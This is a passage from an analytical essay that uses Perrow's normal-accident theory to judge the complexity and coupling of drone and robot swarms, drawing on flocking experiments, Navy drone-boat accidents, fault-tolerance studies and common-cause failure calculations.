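There is a good case that a flock like the one near Bordeaux is not complex in Perrow's sense. The researchers chose its rules to produce flocking, could bring about either state at will, and know roughly which gains produce each. The drones' interactions are planned, familiar and visible to anyone watching. Perrow observed that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had since become more linear or more loosely coupled, and charting a flock's behaviour is one way to bring about such a change.

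It also matters little that nobody can predict each drone's path. Daniel Trusilo, a researcher writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, points out that individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable. A commander who needs a valley searched may not care which drone searches which end. A single drone's path matters more in an armed swarm, where it may decide who is hurt.

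Planned rules can still contribute to an accident. The essay *when accidents are normal*, which summarises Perrow's theory, notes that one of the failures that combine in a normal accident may even be a component working correctly. Drones that turn to follow a faulty neighbour would fit that description. A flock is worth examining closely because the drones' responses to one another give a fault more ways to spread. But those responses don't make the flock's ordinary flying unexpected, so emergence alone is weak evidence that a swarm is complex.

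A more serious objection is that the researchers' knowledge covers only the conditions they tested. They flew ten drones at one site over two days. The transition shifted when they moved from simulation to real aircraft. In simulation, it also shifted when they doubled the flock, and adding an intruder tripled the alignment gain at which polarisation levelled off. Other tests leave out the moments when trouble is likely. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) measured real quadcopters against Reynolds's rules but used only data from steady flight, excluding take-off, landing and the moves into position. Many swarm designs have no outdoor results. Phillips and colleagues found that, of 330 recent papers on controlling, verifying or tasking swarms, 8% included an outdoor experiment and 1% included one with more than three drones.

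Designers can also know where a flock is sensitive without knowing what it will do there. Verdoucq and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity that speeds up a flock's reactions near the transition also makes the flock more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings. A small position error that would fade in a strongly aligned flock could turn the whole group near the transition. The designers would have anticipated that some disturbance might have this effect, but not which error would cause it or which way the drones would go.

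The swarm's operators may not have the designers' knowledge either. At Three Mile Island, an engineer's written warning was no help to operators who did not have it in mind. A chart of gains and flock states in a journal would be no more help to an operator whose screen shows only the drones' positions. Polarisation is easy to calculate during flight, so a display could show when it starts to fluctuate.

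Such measurements would also help with a weakness in Perrow's method. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow admitted he might have judged a system's complexity partly by how often it had accidents. They recommend classifying each system by its design features rather than its industry. For a flock, those features include its gains and its size, and engineers can measure their effects before any accident. By that standard, the ten drones near Bordeaux were closer to the linear side of the chart at an alignment gain of 0.4 than at 0.15, and adding ten more drones could move the flock back towards the complex side even if the gain stayed the same.

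## Judging complexity: interactions that nobody planned

Drones also affect one another in ways their designers did not write into their rules. They block one another's paths, crowd the same radio channel, act on old reports of where the others are, and set off one another's safety functions. These interactions are complex in Perrow's sense if the swarm's operators do not expect them or cannot see them.

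### Crowding

Interference begins when a second robot is added. In small groups, the extra help usually outweighs the interference. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* describes simulations of up to five communicating robots gathering objects, in which adding one to three robots to a single worker improved performance. In larger groups, the interference can outweigh the help, as it did for Milner and colleagues' warehouse robots.

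Hamann, Aust and Reina, in *Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms*, sort swarms by how performance changes as robots are added: it rises in a straight line, levels off, or rises and then falls. They suggest using the shape of the curve to form hypotheses about its causes, including chains of interference events in crowded conditions. Such a chain might start when one robot swerves to avoid another and enters the path of a third, which swerves in turn. The number of swerves climbs steeply once crowding makes each one cause nearly one more, even though every robot follows its avoidance rule correctly.

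Avoiding collisions can also reduce how much information a swarm collects. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) simulated robots that sampled their surroundings and turned on the spot when others came too close. Each robot had to move a set distance between samples, so a robot that kept turning stopped collecting data. In a crowd, the swarm's collective judgement could therefore get worse even though every sensor worked.

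Crowding can reduce performance abruptly. *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?* (2023) describes a simulated warehouse in which self-driving hangers carried goods to their destinations. Throughput rose in step with the arrival rate until about 10,000 units an hour, when a few runs seized up. At higher rates more runs seized up, until eventually all of them did. Between those two points, some runs worked at full performance while others under the same load delivered almost nothing.

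An average hides this. If seven runs out of ten deliver 10,000 units an hour and three deliver none, the average is 7,000. A designer who looked only at the average would expect a moderate loss, but the operator would get either full throughput or a standstill. The designer could find the dangerous range by simulation but could not predict which day the swarm would seize up. Owners also have a reason to run a swarm near that range, because throughput is highest right beside it.

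### Where adding drones stops helping

In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) ran millions of simulations to find such limits in military tasks. In one task, 4 to 20 underwater drones divided an area between them, swept it with sonar and carried the results back to base. The simulation removed drones at random, as mines or breakdowns might. A drone's results were lost with it unless it had already passed them to a neighbour. Drones that could communicate also rearranged the search to cover for the missing ones.

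The researchers found that they could combine the main quantities into a single number, the effective swarm size:

*N*eff = *V* × *R* × (*N* − 1) / (*λ* × *A*)

Here *N* is the number of drones, *V* their speed, *R* the range of their sonar, *λ* the rate at which drones are lost, and *A* the area. The share of the area covered rises steeply until the effective size reaches about 1, then levels off near 100%, so further drones add little. For drones that cannot communicate, *N* replaces *N* − 1, and full coverage requires an effective size above 10.

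Suppose the sonar reaches 10 metres, a drone travels 10 kilometres on average before it is lost, and the area is one square kilometre. The effective size is then (*N* − 1) / 10, and 11 drones are enough. Without communication, the formula gives more than 100. That is far beyond the 20 that Clark and colleagues simulated, but it suggests how much depends on the messages. The model left out lost packets, delays and limited bandwidth. If a planner bought 11 drones on this basis, a radio fault could leave coverage far below plan with most of the drones still working.

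In another task, defending drones chased targets that scattered in different directions. Doubling the number of defenders multiplied the number of targets they could handle efficiently by about 2.8. But the standard method sent out every available defender. In one example it used ten, while a planner that optimised the routes caught the same targets with five. Whether extra drones help therefore depends on the software as well as on the number of drones. Clark and colleagues stress that their formulas hold only for the models they studied. A third task, a battle between two swarms, also had a sharp threshold.

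They also argue that intuition and simple calculation often cannot predict these thresholds. Simulation can, but a threshold moves when drones fly more slowly, see less far or disappear faster than expected. Bad weather or an enemy can cause all of these during a mission.

### Crowded channels and old information

*Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) separates congestion in movement from congestion in communication. Communication congestion arises when robots pass on conflicting stored estimates of the current situation. It depends on how recent and accurate those estimates are and how far the messages travel. Sending more messages may not fix it, because some will spread old estimates further.

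Some of the best measurements from real aircraft come from the Naval Postgraduate School in California. The U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) reported that a team from the school flew 50 autonomous aircraft at Camp Roberts on 27 August 2015, five weeks after setting a record of 30. Connecticut Public (2015) covered earlier attempts, in which the team launched drones from something like a giant slingshot and aimed for a swarm of 24.

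*Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team flew 50 aircraft at once. They prepared 68 because experience had taught them to prepare four for every three they wanted to fly. They launched 51, including a replacement for one that behaved abnormally, which they took out of the formation and landed manually. Launching took just over 28 minutes of a battery life of about 50 minutes, and all 50 aircraft were in the air together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

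Each aircraft broadcast its position ten times a second and its status twice, making 600 broadcasts a second across all 50 aircraft. On the ground, most aircraft received six to ten of each neighbour's ten position reports. Once 25 were in the air, almost nothing passed between them and the 25 still waiting, although each aircraft had raised its transmitting power tenfold after take-off. With all 50 flying, messages passed fairly well within each group of 25 but less reliably between the two groups. In *Swarming Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Benson (2018), a US Army major, describes distributed control as a way to ensure that a swarm never loses its cohesion. At Camp Roberts, the cohesion that distributed control could provide would have been limited by how reliably messages got through.

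Missing messages could also have split the swarm over who was leading it. In one of the behaviours tested, each aircraft's software chose as leader whichever member of its group was flying highest according to its own stored table of positions. If the tables matched, every aircraft followed the same leader. If the highest aircraft left, as the abnormal one did, and half the group missed the message, that half would keep following it while the other half followed the next-highest aircraft. Position reports could also be out of date. At a cruising speed of 18 metres a second, a report that is two seconds old can be 36 metres out. The software reduced this error by projecting each aircraft forward along its last known course, but the projection goes wrong as soon as that aircraft turns.

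Chung and colleagues did not report that this happened, and their layout would have limited the damage if it had. They gave each aircraft its own altitude, 15 metres from the next, in one of two side-by-side stacks. The software controlled altitude separately from leader-following, so an aircraft following the wrong leader would probably have stayed in its own layer. Fifty aircraft flown this way are closer to the linear side of Perrow's chart than a much smaller flock without layers. The paper gives no cause for the abnormal flight, but it looks like an ordinary component failure because the trouble stayed with one aircraft and a pilot was able to take over.

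Headline numbers from later trials need the same caution. The Defense Post (2021) reported that a British swarm trial had flown more than 220 sorties in two weeks, with five types and sizes of fixed-wing drone. That is enough for all 20 of the project's drones to fly together 11 times, but a count of sorties doesn't show how many flew together or how often an operator had to step in. The mixture of types is probably a harder test than the number, because drones with different speeds and turning circles can interfere with one another in more ways.

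### A safety rule at the end of a tow rope

The US Navy's 2025 drone-boat tests combined hulls and software from several companies. The tests were part of Replicator, a billion-dollar Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones quickly. BlackSea Technologies built one of the boats, the 16-foot GARC, and L3Harris and Anduril supplied rival programs for steering it autonomously.

On 23 June, a GARC capsized the boat that was towing it out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints the account in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which the accident unfolded like this:

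1. Support boats were towing the GARCs out to sea with their engines in neutral. A safety lock was supposed to keep autonomy mode off until they were well away from the harbour.
2. An operator on the dock sent one GARC a message by mistake, which released its lock.
3. Autonomy mode came on and the GARC lurched forward.
4. In that mode, the GARC had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat.
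5. It sped off, slowed, sped up again and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way of taking control. The towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water.
6. The GARC turned round and came back at speed. A second captain steered into its path, and a third boat picked up the first captain, who had no serious injuries. The whole episode had lasted three minutes.

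Keeping 80 metres from everything is a sensible rule on the open sea. But the GARC was on a tow rope, presumably much shorter than that, so it could not get that far away, and each attempt would have pulled on the towboat. The rule and the rope were both meant to keep people safe, but together they endangered the captain. This would explain why the GARC dashed away from the towboat but not why it came back, for which Manson found no clear reason.

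Other accounts differ on how much went wrong. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said only that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine, after which the GARC accelerated past the towboat and capsized it. Reuters cited a single anonymous source with direct knowledge, who blamed both human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. L3Harris, whose software was steering the GARC, told Manson that the operator was not its employee and that the software could control vessels from different manufacturers.

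On Manson's account, this was a small system accident. A single message could release the lock, the towboat had no override, and the keep-away rule became active while the rope was attached. Nobody running the test seems to have anticipated that combination. However, a reviewer could easily have asked what autonomy mode would do to a boat under tow, and Perrow did not count accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes as system accidents. If the Navy's shorter version is complete, the capsizing was closer to a component failure. The repairs fit Manson's account better, since engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. The display addresses the kind of problem operators at Three Mile Island had with their lamps.

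The accident is weaker evidence about swarms, because it involved one drone and the people around it. According to Isegoria's extract, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable sending an unmanned vessel into a scenario where it had to coordinate with others. But incompatible safety rules could have a similar effect between drones. Suppose one company's boat has to keep 80 metres from everything, while another company's has to stay within 50 metres of its neighbour to keep radio contact. The first boat moves away, the second follows, and the chase continues until one runs out of room. Each company could test its own boats for months without seeing this.

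### Boats that stopped

A month before the capsizing, the Navy had tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation, which found that the boats rejected their inputs, idled automatically and lay dead in the water. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. The idle boats quickly became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked through the night and until nine in the morning to tow them ashore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately.

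The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that a software fault had stopped the boats and that engineers had fixed it before testing resumed. The company added that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions, and so are the right place to find such problems.

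Idling when something is wrong with the commands would be a good safeguard for a single boat in open water, but it became a hazard here because many boats did it at once, at night and among other vessels. On the available evidence, this was still a component failure, although it affected many boats together. Anyone who knew that the boats had stopped could foresee that they would drift, block the way and need towing. The verdict would change if two companies' programs had each worked as intended but interpreted the same command differently. The term "software fault" is too broad to rule that out, though the sailors' complaint about the configuration suggests a wrong setting.

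In July, during another test off California, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and apparently continued on its course afterwards.

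There is too little public information to classify this collision. Reuters, again citing its one anonymous source, attributed it to the same mixture of software failures and human error as the capsizing. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Neither article establishes whether the moving boat was steering itself or had a remote operator, or whether it had detected the boat in front of it. The crash would be a component failure if a sensor had broken, but a system accident if, for example, the repair work had stopped the stalled boat from broadcasting its position and the other boat relied on those broadcasts to avoid it. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, but that doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused the crash. There is also no sign that a safety function stalled the boat, so the collision is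 not a clear case of a safeguard causing harm.

It does show that a stopped drone can endanger one that is still moving. The aircraft at Camp Roberts had a safer way to stop. When the software on one of them detected an unexpected or unsafe state, it switched off the cooperative behaviours and sent the aircraft to circle at a safe holding position. The planners had set aside airspace for this and separated the aircraft by altitude. Boats share one surface, so a boat that stops in place is safe only if the others can detect it and have room to steer around it.

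## Judging coupling: what happens when single drones fail

The boat that stalled off California endangered another because it stayed in the way. Perrow's second axis, coupling, covers effects like this. Swarms have a reputation for coping well when single drones fail, and for some tasks they deserve it.

### The argument for loose coupling

A swarm of identical drones meets several of Perrow's criteria for loose coupling. No single drone is essential, because any other can take over its task. The tasks often have no fixed order, and the remaining drones can finish late. Spares are affordable if the drones are attritable, meaning cheap enough that the owner accepts losing them. If all this holds, performance should fall gradually as drones fail, which engineers call graceful degradation. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, add that a swarm without a leader has no single point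 whose failure stops everything, and that simple robots are more reliable than complex ones.

Simulated searches support this view. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions*, Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues (2026) simulated eight small drones searching a grid of 64 squares for one target. When a drone developed a battery fault, the software released its squares and auctioned them among the other drones. In 100 runs of each scenario, the drones found and confirmed the target 99% of the time with no drones lost, 97% with one lost and 93% with two lost. The remaining drones took over a failed drone's squares after 13 to 18 seconds on average.

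The search slowed down more than one would expect from these success rates. Its mean duration rose from 223 seconds to 307 with one drone lost and 382 with two. If the six survivors had shared the work of eight drones without any other loss of efficiency, they would have needed about 297 seconds. Their actual time was only slightly shorter than the 414 seconds taken by an intact team of four. Durations varied widely between runs, so the exact penalty is uncertain, but a planner should not assume that losing a quarter of the drones reduces speed by only a quarter.

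*Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm* (Amir and Bruckstein, 2019) considers much heavier losses. Robots enter an unknown area one after another and spread out until one has settled at every location, and any robot may crash whenever it moves. The paper proves that, for large areas, the upper limit on the time they need grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* measures how often robots crash. Compared with no crashes, the limit is twice as high at *c* = 0.5 and five times as high at *c* = 0.8, so crashes delay the robots but do not stop them from filling the area. The proof assumes an endless supply of new robots. It also assumes that crashed robots do not block the others, as when a crashed aircraft falls to the ground, and much of the case for loose coupling depends on this second assumption.

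### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested what happens when a failed robot stays where it is. They gave ten e-pucks (small wheeled robots) the task of moving together to an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not the beacon's direction or distance, so no robot could find the beacon alone.

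The group found the beacon by following three rules:

1. A robot turns away from any other robot that comes too close.
2. A robot that has not had to do this for 2.5 seconds turns towards its estimate of the swarm's centre, which it bases on the infrared signals that its neighbours flash.
3. A robot in the beacon's light keeps slightly further from its neighbours than a robot in shadow does.

The robots at the front block the light from those behind. The front robots keep a larger distance, so they turn away sooner from the robots behind them, which tends to send them towards the beacon. The second rule then draws the rest after them. These small moves carried the group forward at about 12 centimetres a minute. The motion is designed emergence, since no robot's program contains the direction of travel. In the experiments it took at least five robots. Two or three could not produce it, presumably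 because they are too few to form a lit front and a shaded rear.

Bjerknes and Winfield then made some robots fail. In a complete failure, the whole robot stopped working. In the partial failure that worried them most, only the motors stopped, and the robot kept sensing and signalling. They measured the recovery time, from the failure until the rest of the swarm had escaped the failed robot's influence.

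| Failure among ten robots | Mean recovery time |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One complete failure | 387 s |
| Two complete failures | 453 s |
| One partial failure | 879 s |
| Two partial failures | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

One complete failure added about a minute, less than the ordinary variation between runs. One partial failure added more than nine minutes. In the six successful runs with two partial failures, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the two broken ones, so two faults could leave half the swarm behind.

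### Why a dead robot does less harm than a stuck one

A robot that fails completely sends no signals, so the others steer around it like any obstacle and move on. If only its motors fail, it still flashes like a healthy robot. The others include it when they estimate the centre of the swarm and keep turning back towards it, so the attraction that keeps the group together also lets one robot's fault hold back the rest.

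Winfield and Nembrini had predicted this for a similar swarm linked by radio. They judged how each of six possible robot faults would affect each of five intended swarm behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. All six serious cases involved a robot that could no longer move but still belonged to the group. The total failure of a robot was the least harmful of the six faults.

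A robot with too little charge to move can hold back the rest of its swarm. *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (Timmis, Ismail and colleagues, 2016) reports a test in which four e-pucks ran until their wheels stopped, then went on signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. In simulation, three such robots out of ten stopped the whole swarm on its way to a beacon. Timmis and colleagues then let healthy robots donate charge to stranded ones. Every robot reached the beacon when one or two had failed, but with more failures some donors ran out of energy themselves. Sharing charge had linked the robots' batteries, so one robot's power failure could now drain another.

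These results do not transfer directly to aircraft. A quadcopter whose motors stop falls out of the swarm, so its neighbours experience a complete failure, though it may also injure people below. The closest equivalent to the anchored e-puck is a drone that hovers in one place because its navigation has failed, or one that keeps flying while broadcasting wrong positions.

Something similar happened at the end of the simulated search by Giacomossi and colleagues. To confirm a target, the three nearest drones had to take up positions around it and agree on what they saw. If one of them crashed, the software dropped it from the vote. But a healthy drone could get trapped on the way by obstacles or other drones. The mission then stalled, because the vote had no time limit. In the runs with battery faults, Giacomossi and colleagues attribute the failed missions to drones trapped like this, not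 to sensor errors.

### How many robots have to work

One robot cannot find the beacon alone, so Bjerknes and Winfield used a *k*-out-of-*N* model, in which a swarm of *N* robots works as long as at least *k* of them do. If one working robot were enough, a swarm of ten would fail only once in ten billion missions, even if each robot had a one-in-ten chance of failing.

Suppose robots fail independently and at a constant rate, with a mean life of *M*. The chance that a given robot is still working after time *t* is *p* = e^(−*t*/*M*). The chance that at least *k* of them are working is

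*R* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, added up for every *i* from *k* to *N*

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots out of *N*. Bjerknes and Winfield took *M* = 480 minutes from a study that followed 13 robots of three makes for two years. After 100 minutes, *p* is about 0.812, so on average about eight of the ten robots are still working.

If at least five of the ten drones have to work, *R* is about 0.995. If at least nine have to work, *R* is the chance that all ten work plus the chance that exactly nine do. The first is 0.812¹⁰, or about 0.125, and the second is 10 × 0.812⁹ × 0.188, or about 0.288, so *R* is about 0.41.

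A swarm of ten robots needs five working ones if failed robots drop out of the way. It needs closer to nine if failed robots hold the swarm in place, because the swarm always recovered from one partial failure but often not from two. It therefore has five spares in the first case and one in the second, although parts break equally often in both. An owner who counts spares without considering how drones fail could greatly overestimate the slack in the system.

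### Why larger swarms recover more slowly

Adding robots seems the obvious remedy, but in this swarm it also lengthens the recovery. If the robots keep the same spacing, the area they cover grows in proportion to *N*, so the swarm's width is *d* = *D*√*N*, where *D* is a constant. Larger swarms of this kind also move more slowly, at a speed *v* = *C*/√*N*, where *C* is another constant. A robot may fail at the front, in the middle or at the back, so on average the swarm has to travel half its own width to leave it behind. The recovery time is

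*t* = *d* / (2*v*) = *D*√*N* / (2*C*/√*N*) = (*D*/2*C*) × *N*

Ten robots took 879 seconds to recover from one partial failure, or 87.9 seconds per robot. At that rate, 40 robots would need 3,516 seconds, nearly an hour.

Failures also come more often in a larger swarm. If robots last 480 minutes on average, one fails about every 48 minutes in a swarm of ten and about every 12 minutes in a swarm of 40. During a single recovery, about 0.3 more robots fail in the swarm of ten, and between four and five in the swarm of 40. If a swarm can tolerate the failure of a tenth of its members, the smaller swarm can tolerate one failure and the larger four. Failures per recovery grow roughly with the square of the swarm's size, while the number it can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size. Beyond a certain size, new anchors appear faster than the swarm can leave the old ones behind.

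The formula gives a reliability of about 0.97 for ten robots and about 0.5 for 40 when *k* is 90% of *N* and *t* is the recovery time. Bjerknes and Winfield report the estimate for 40 robots, which is the chance that no more than four of them fail within one recovery time, not the chance that they complete a mission.

The estimate assumes that every failure is of the anchoring kind, that the swarm stays round as it grows, and that robots fail independently, which excludes faults that strike many at once. The 90% threshold comes from trials with ten robots, and the mean life comes from other machines. Bjerknes and Winfield accept that the true figure could be higher or lower, but maintain that a swarm of this type must eventually stop working as it grows.

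The figure of 40 should not be applied to aircraft. A flock 100 metres wide flying at 18 metres a second would travel half its width in less than three seconds, and few drones would fail in that time. The danger is that the flock may not break free at all, because its members keep turning back towards the faulty drone.

Tripling the robots' mean life to 24 hours raises the swarm size at which reliability is still 0.9 from about 20 robots to 70. This counts against very cheap drones, because low-cost robots fail more often, as Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka point out in *Pausing Makes Perfect*. A lower price lets an operator buy more spares, but the swarm also needs more of them.

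### Predicting, detecting and isolating faults

A swarm could avoid anchoring if its members recognised a faulty neighbour and stopped responding to it. The usual test treats a robot as failed when it stops answering messages. This detects robots that have failed completely, which do the least harm, but misses those that have stopped moving and still answer.

Shefi and colleagues simulated robots that identify stopped neighbours by watching for movement. A robot that cannot reliably measure its own motion can tell whether a neighbour is moving only while standing still. Each robot therefore paused for a fraction of a second from time to time, noted which neighbours were motionless, and treated those as obstacles during its next move. Without the pauses, one stopped robot disrupted a dense swarm of 55, while a sparser swarm of 25 slowly escaped even when a fifth of its members had stopped.

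The pauses let swarms of every tested size escape, but they created two new problems. Healthy robots that were pausing looked broken to others, so even a swarm with no faults was less orderly than before. Ending each pause as soon as 70% of the visible neighbours were moving reduced these false alarms. The swarm also sometimes split into groups that headed in different directions. Shefi and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that robots seemed to stay together better when they could see further but not through one another.

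Faults that come and go are harder to catch, because the robot may be working normally when its neighbours check it. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) simulated formations of 20 robots in which position data passed from a leader through several other robots. One robot's bad data could put those further down the chain out of place. Each robot therefore set up backup routes to the leader in advance and compared the data from its normal route with data from the backups. If at least half of the comparisons indicated a fault, it switched to a backup, then returned to its normal route once the readings had settled. A timer kept it from switching back and forth too quickly.

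Oğuz and colleagues removed up to 45% of the robots at random, and the rest could still find backup routes. The method adds slack to the formation, but it assumes that the leader has no faults. If the leader sent wrong data, the normal and backup routes would carry the same error.

A third approach is to service robots before they fail. In *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) simulated five robots digging a tunnel while dust gradually clogged their motors and tools. A clogged motor first draws more power to keep up its speed, and slows down only when it can draw no more. Each robot monitored its own power use and went for maintenance when it rose too high.

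*Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) compared this policy with switching faulty robots off and sending out replacements. In its simulations, between 5 and 20 robots collected items and carried them to a base. The fault detection method, from O'Keeffe's earlier *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024), imitates the way antibodies multiply. Each robot records patterns in its speed, turning and power use. A pattern gains weight when it matches what the robot is doing now and loses weight when the other robots behave the same way. If only one robot keeps showing a pattern, that pattern eventually counts as a fault.

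With this detector, sending robots home worked better than switching them off in every case except one, in which five robots were too few for the task anyway. Switching a robot off stops anchoring because it turns a partial failure into a complete one, but the dead robots accumulated. A healthy robot spent extra time steering around a dead one, which made it more likely to break down in the same place and enlarge the obstacle. In narrow corridors, dead robots sometimes blocked the way completely, so a complete failure is harmless only where the other robots have room to pass.

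Robots did best when they went home for maintenance with their worst part at roughly 60% to 80% of its original condition. Those that left earlier wasted time on needless trips, and those that left later sometimes struggled to get back. For a drone, the right moment would also depend on how far it was from a safe landing place.

These four studies used simulation, so they show which remedies are plausible for drones but not how well they would work in flight. O'Keeffe's detector compares each robot with its neighbours, so it could miss wear that affects all of them equally.

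### Which tasks degrade gracefully

Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish parallel work, which any robot could finish alone given enough time, from teamwork, which requires several robots to interact. A swarm doing parallel work is more likely to degrade gracefully. O'Keeffe's experiments show that the setting also matters. Some robots always knew their position, while others could work it out only through an unbroken chain of neighbours leading back to the base. The table gives the median number of items that each healthy robot in a swarm of ten collected in 15 minutes.

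| Setting | No faults | Two of ten with failing motors |
|---|---|---|
| Open arena, robots know their position | 10 | 10 |
| Open arena, robots depend on a chain | 10 | 10 |
| Corridors, robots know their position | 6 | 6 |
| Corridors, robots depend on a chain | 4 | 0 |

The two faults did not spread to the healthy robots with only the corridors or only the chain, but with both, they stopped the healthy robots from collecting anything. With 20 robots, the healthy ones collected five items each in the combined setting, with or without the faults. The extra robots loosened the coupling here, which is consistent with the argument for swarms, although ten had seemed enough in the other three settings.

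Independent search degrades gracefully if the surviving drones learn what the lost drone had and had not covered. In one illustration from Clark and colleagues' underwater search, vehicle losses cut coverage from 100% to 66% when the vehicles shared no information and so could not fill the gaps. Even when drones can divide a task between them, then, much of the slack depends on their radio links.

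Holding a formation is usually a poorer candidate for tight coupling, though this depends on the formation's purpose. If drones only have to fill a shape, any survivor can move into any gap. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) compares three ways of doing this. When survivors moved towards empty parts of the shape, coverage was 97.1% after 10% of the agents were lost and 93.9% after 50% were lost. With the baseline method, the corresponding figures were 91.9% and 83.1%.

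A travelling formation is more tightly coupled if each drone sets its position by another's. If a drone is lost, the rest may be able to close the gap, but a drone that stays in formation and reports the wrong position can lead all those behind it off course. Flocks whose members attract one another have the same weakness, as shown by the robots that turned back towards their broken neighbours.

One mission can include both loosely and tightly coupled tasks. Drones may fly out in formation, search separately and then gather around what they find, so their coupling loosens for the search and tightens again when they gather. In Giacomossi and colleagues' simulation, a spare drone was useful during the search because it could take over a lost drone's squares, but at the confirmation stage it could be one of the drones blocking the way.

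## Judging coupling: failures that many drones share

Spare drones loosen a swarm's coupling only if they still work when the others fail. In 2011 the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators, which could replace one another if some broke down. But they were on low ground, and a tsunami that topped the plant's 30-foot wall disabled 12 of them, as Scharre recounts. This was a common-cause failure, and drones of the same model may share even more than a location. They run the same software, receive the same updates, rely on the same positioning signal and radio network, and can withstand the same wind.

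### A hundred drones and one shared fault

Suppose a mission needs 80 drones and its commander sends 100. Each has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, so on average five fail. The mission fails only if at least 21 drones do. The chance of that is about one in 50 million, by the same *k*-out-of-*N* calculation as for the robots that searched for a beacon.

If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that stops all the drones together, the mission's risk of failure becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00000002, which is almost exactly 1%. This is nearly half a million times higher than the risk without that fault.

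| Drones sent (80 needed) | Risk from independent failures alone | Risk with a 1% shared fault added |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 25% | 26% |
| 90 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.000002% | 1.0% |
| 200 | practically zero | 1.0% |

The first few spares help a lot, but beyond 100 drones, adding more of the same kind does almost nothing. The owner can reduce the remaining 1% risk only by making the shared fault rarer or by including drones that it does not affect.

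Testing may not reveal the shared fault. Testing the drones one at a time can measure the 5% accurately without revealing anything about the 1%. Even after 100 full missions, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the shared fault has never appeared. The fault also doesn't have to stop every drone, because losing any 21 ends this mission.

### Identical machines and varied people

Software makes shared faults likely because all drones of the same model run the same code. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing has in some cases cut errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a drone with a million lines of code would carry 100 to 500 errors, and its spares would carry the same ones. Most of these errors would rarely matter, but one error can make many drones fail at once if they all meet the condition that triggers it. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard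 computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the date line, even though its location was well known.

Scharre's 2016 argument about autonomous weapons starts from shared failures. Thousands of identical weapons could make the same mistake in the same way. People also make mistakes in war, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way, because different people may reach different conclusions in the same situation. Scharre wants armed forces to consider the damage that all the weapons of one type could do if they began to fail together, as well as the damage a single weapon could do.

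This concern remains even if the machines make fewer mistakes on average. Suppose 1,000 human operators each independently misidentify a target 1% of the time. Usually about ten of them are wrong on a given occasion, and rarely more than 30. Suppose also that 1,000 identical weapons have a 0.5% chance of all making the same error, and otherwise make none. They average only five errors per occasion, but about once in every 200 occasions they make 1,000 at once.

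Human operators do not always act differently from one another, however, as Scharre's own account of the Patriot air defence system shows. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first case, the computer misclassified a British Tornado as a missile, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. The army then put its batteries on standby. The second shoot-down, nine days later, had a different cause. Scharre concludes that people prevented a repeat of the first error, which might have recurred in a fully autonomous system. But an army investigation also criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". Crews who all trust the same computer are likely to repeat its errors, so their mistakes are no longer independent.

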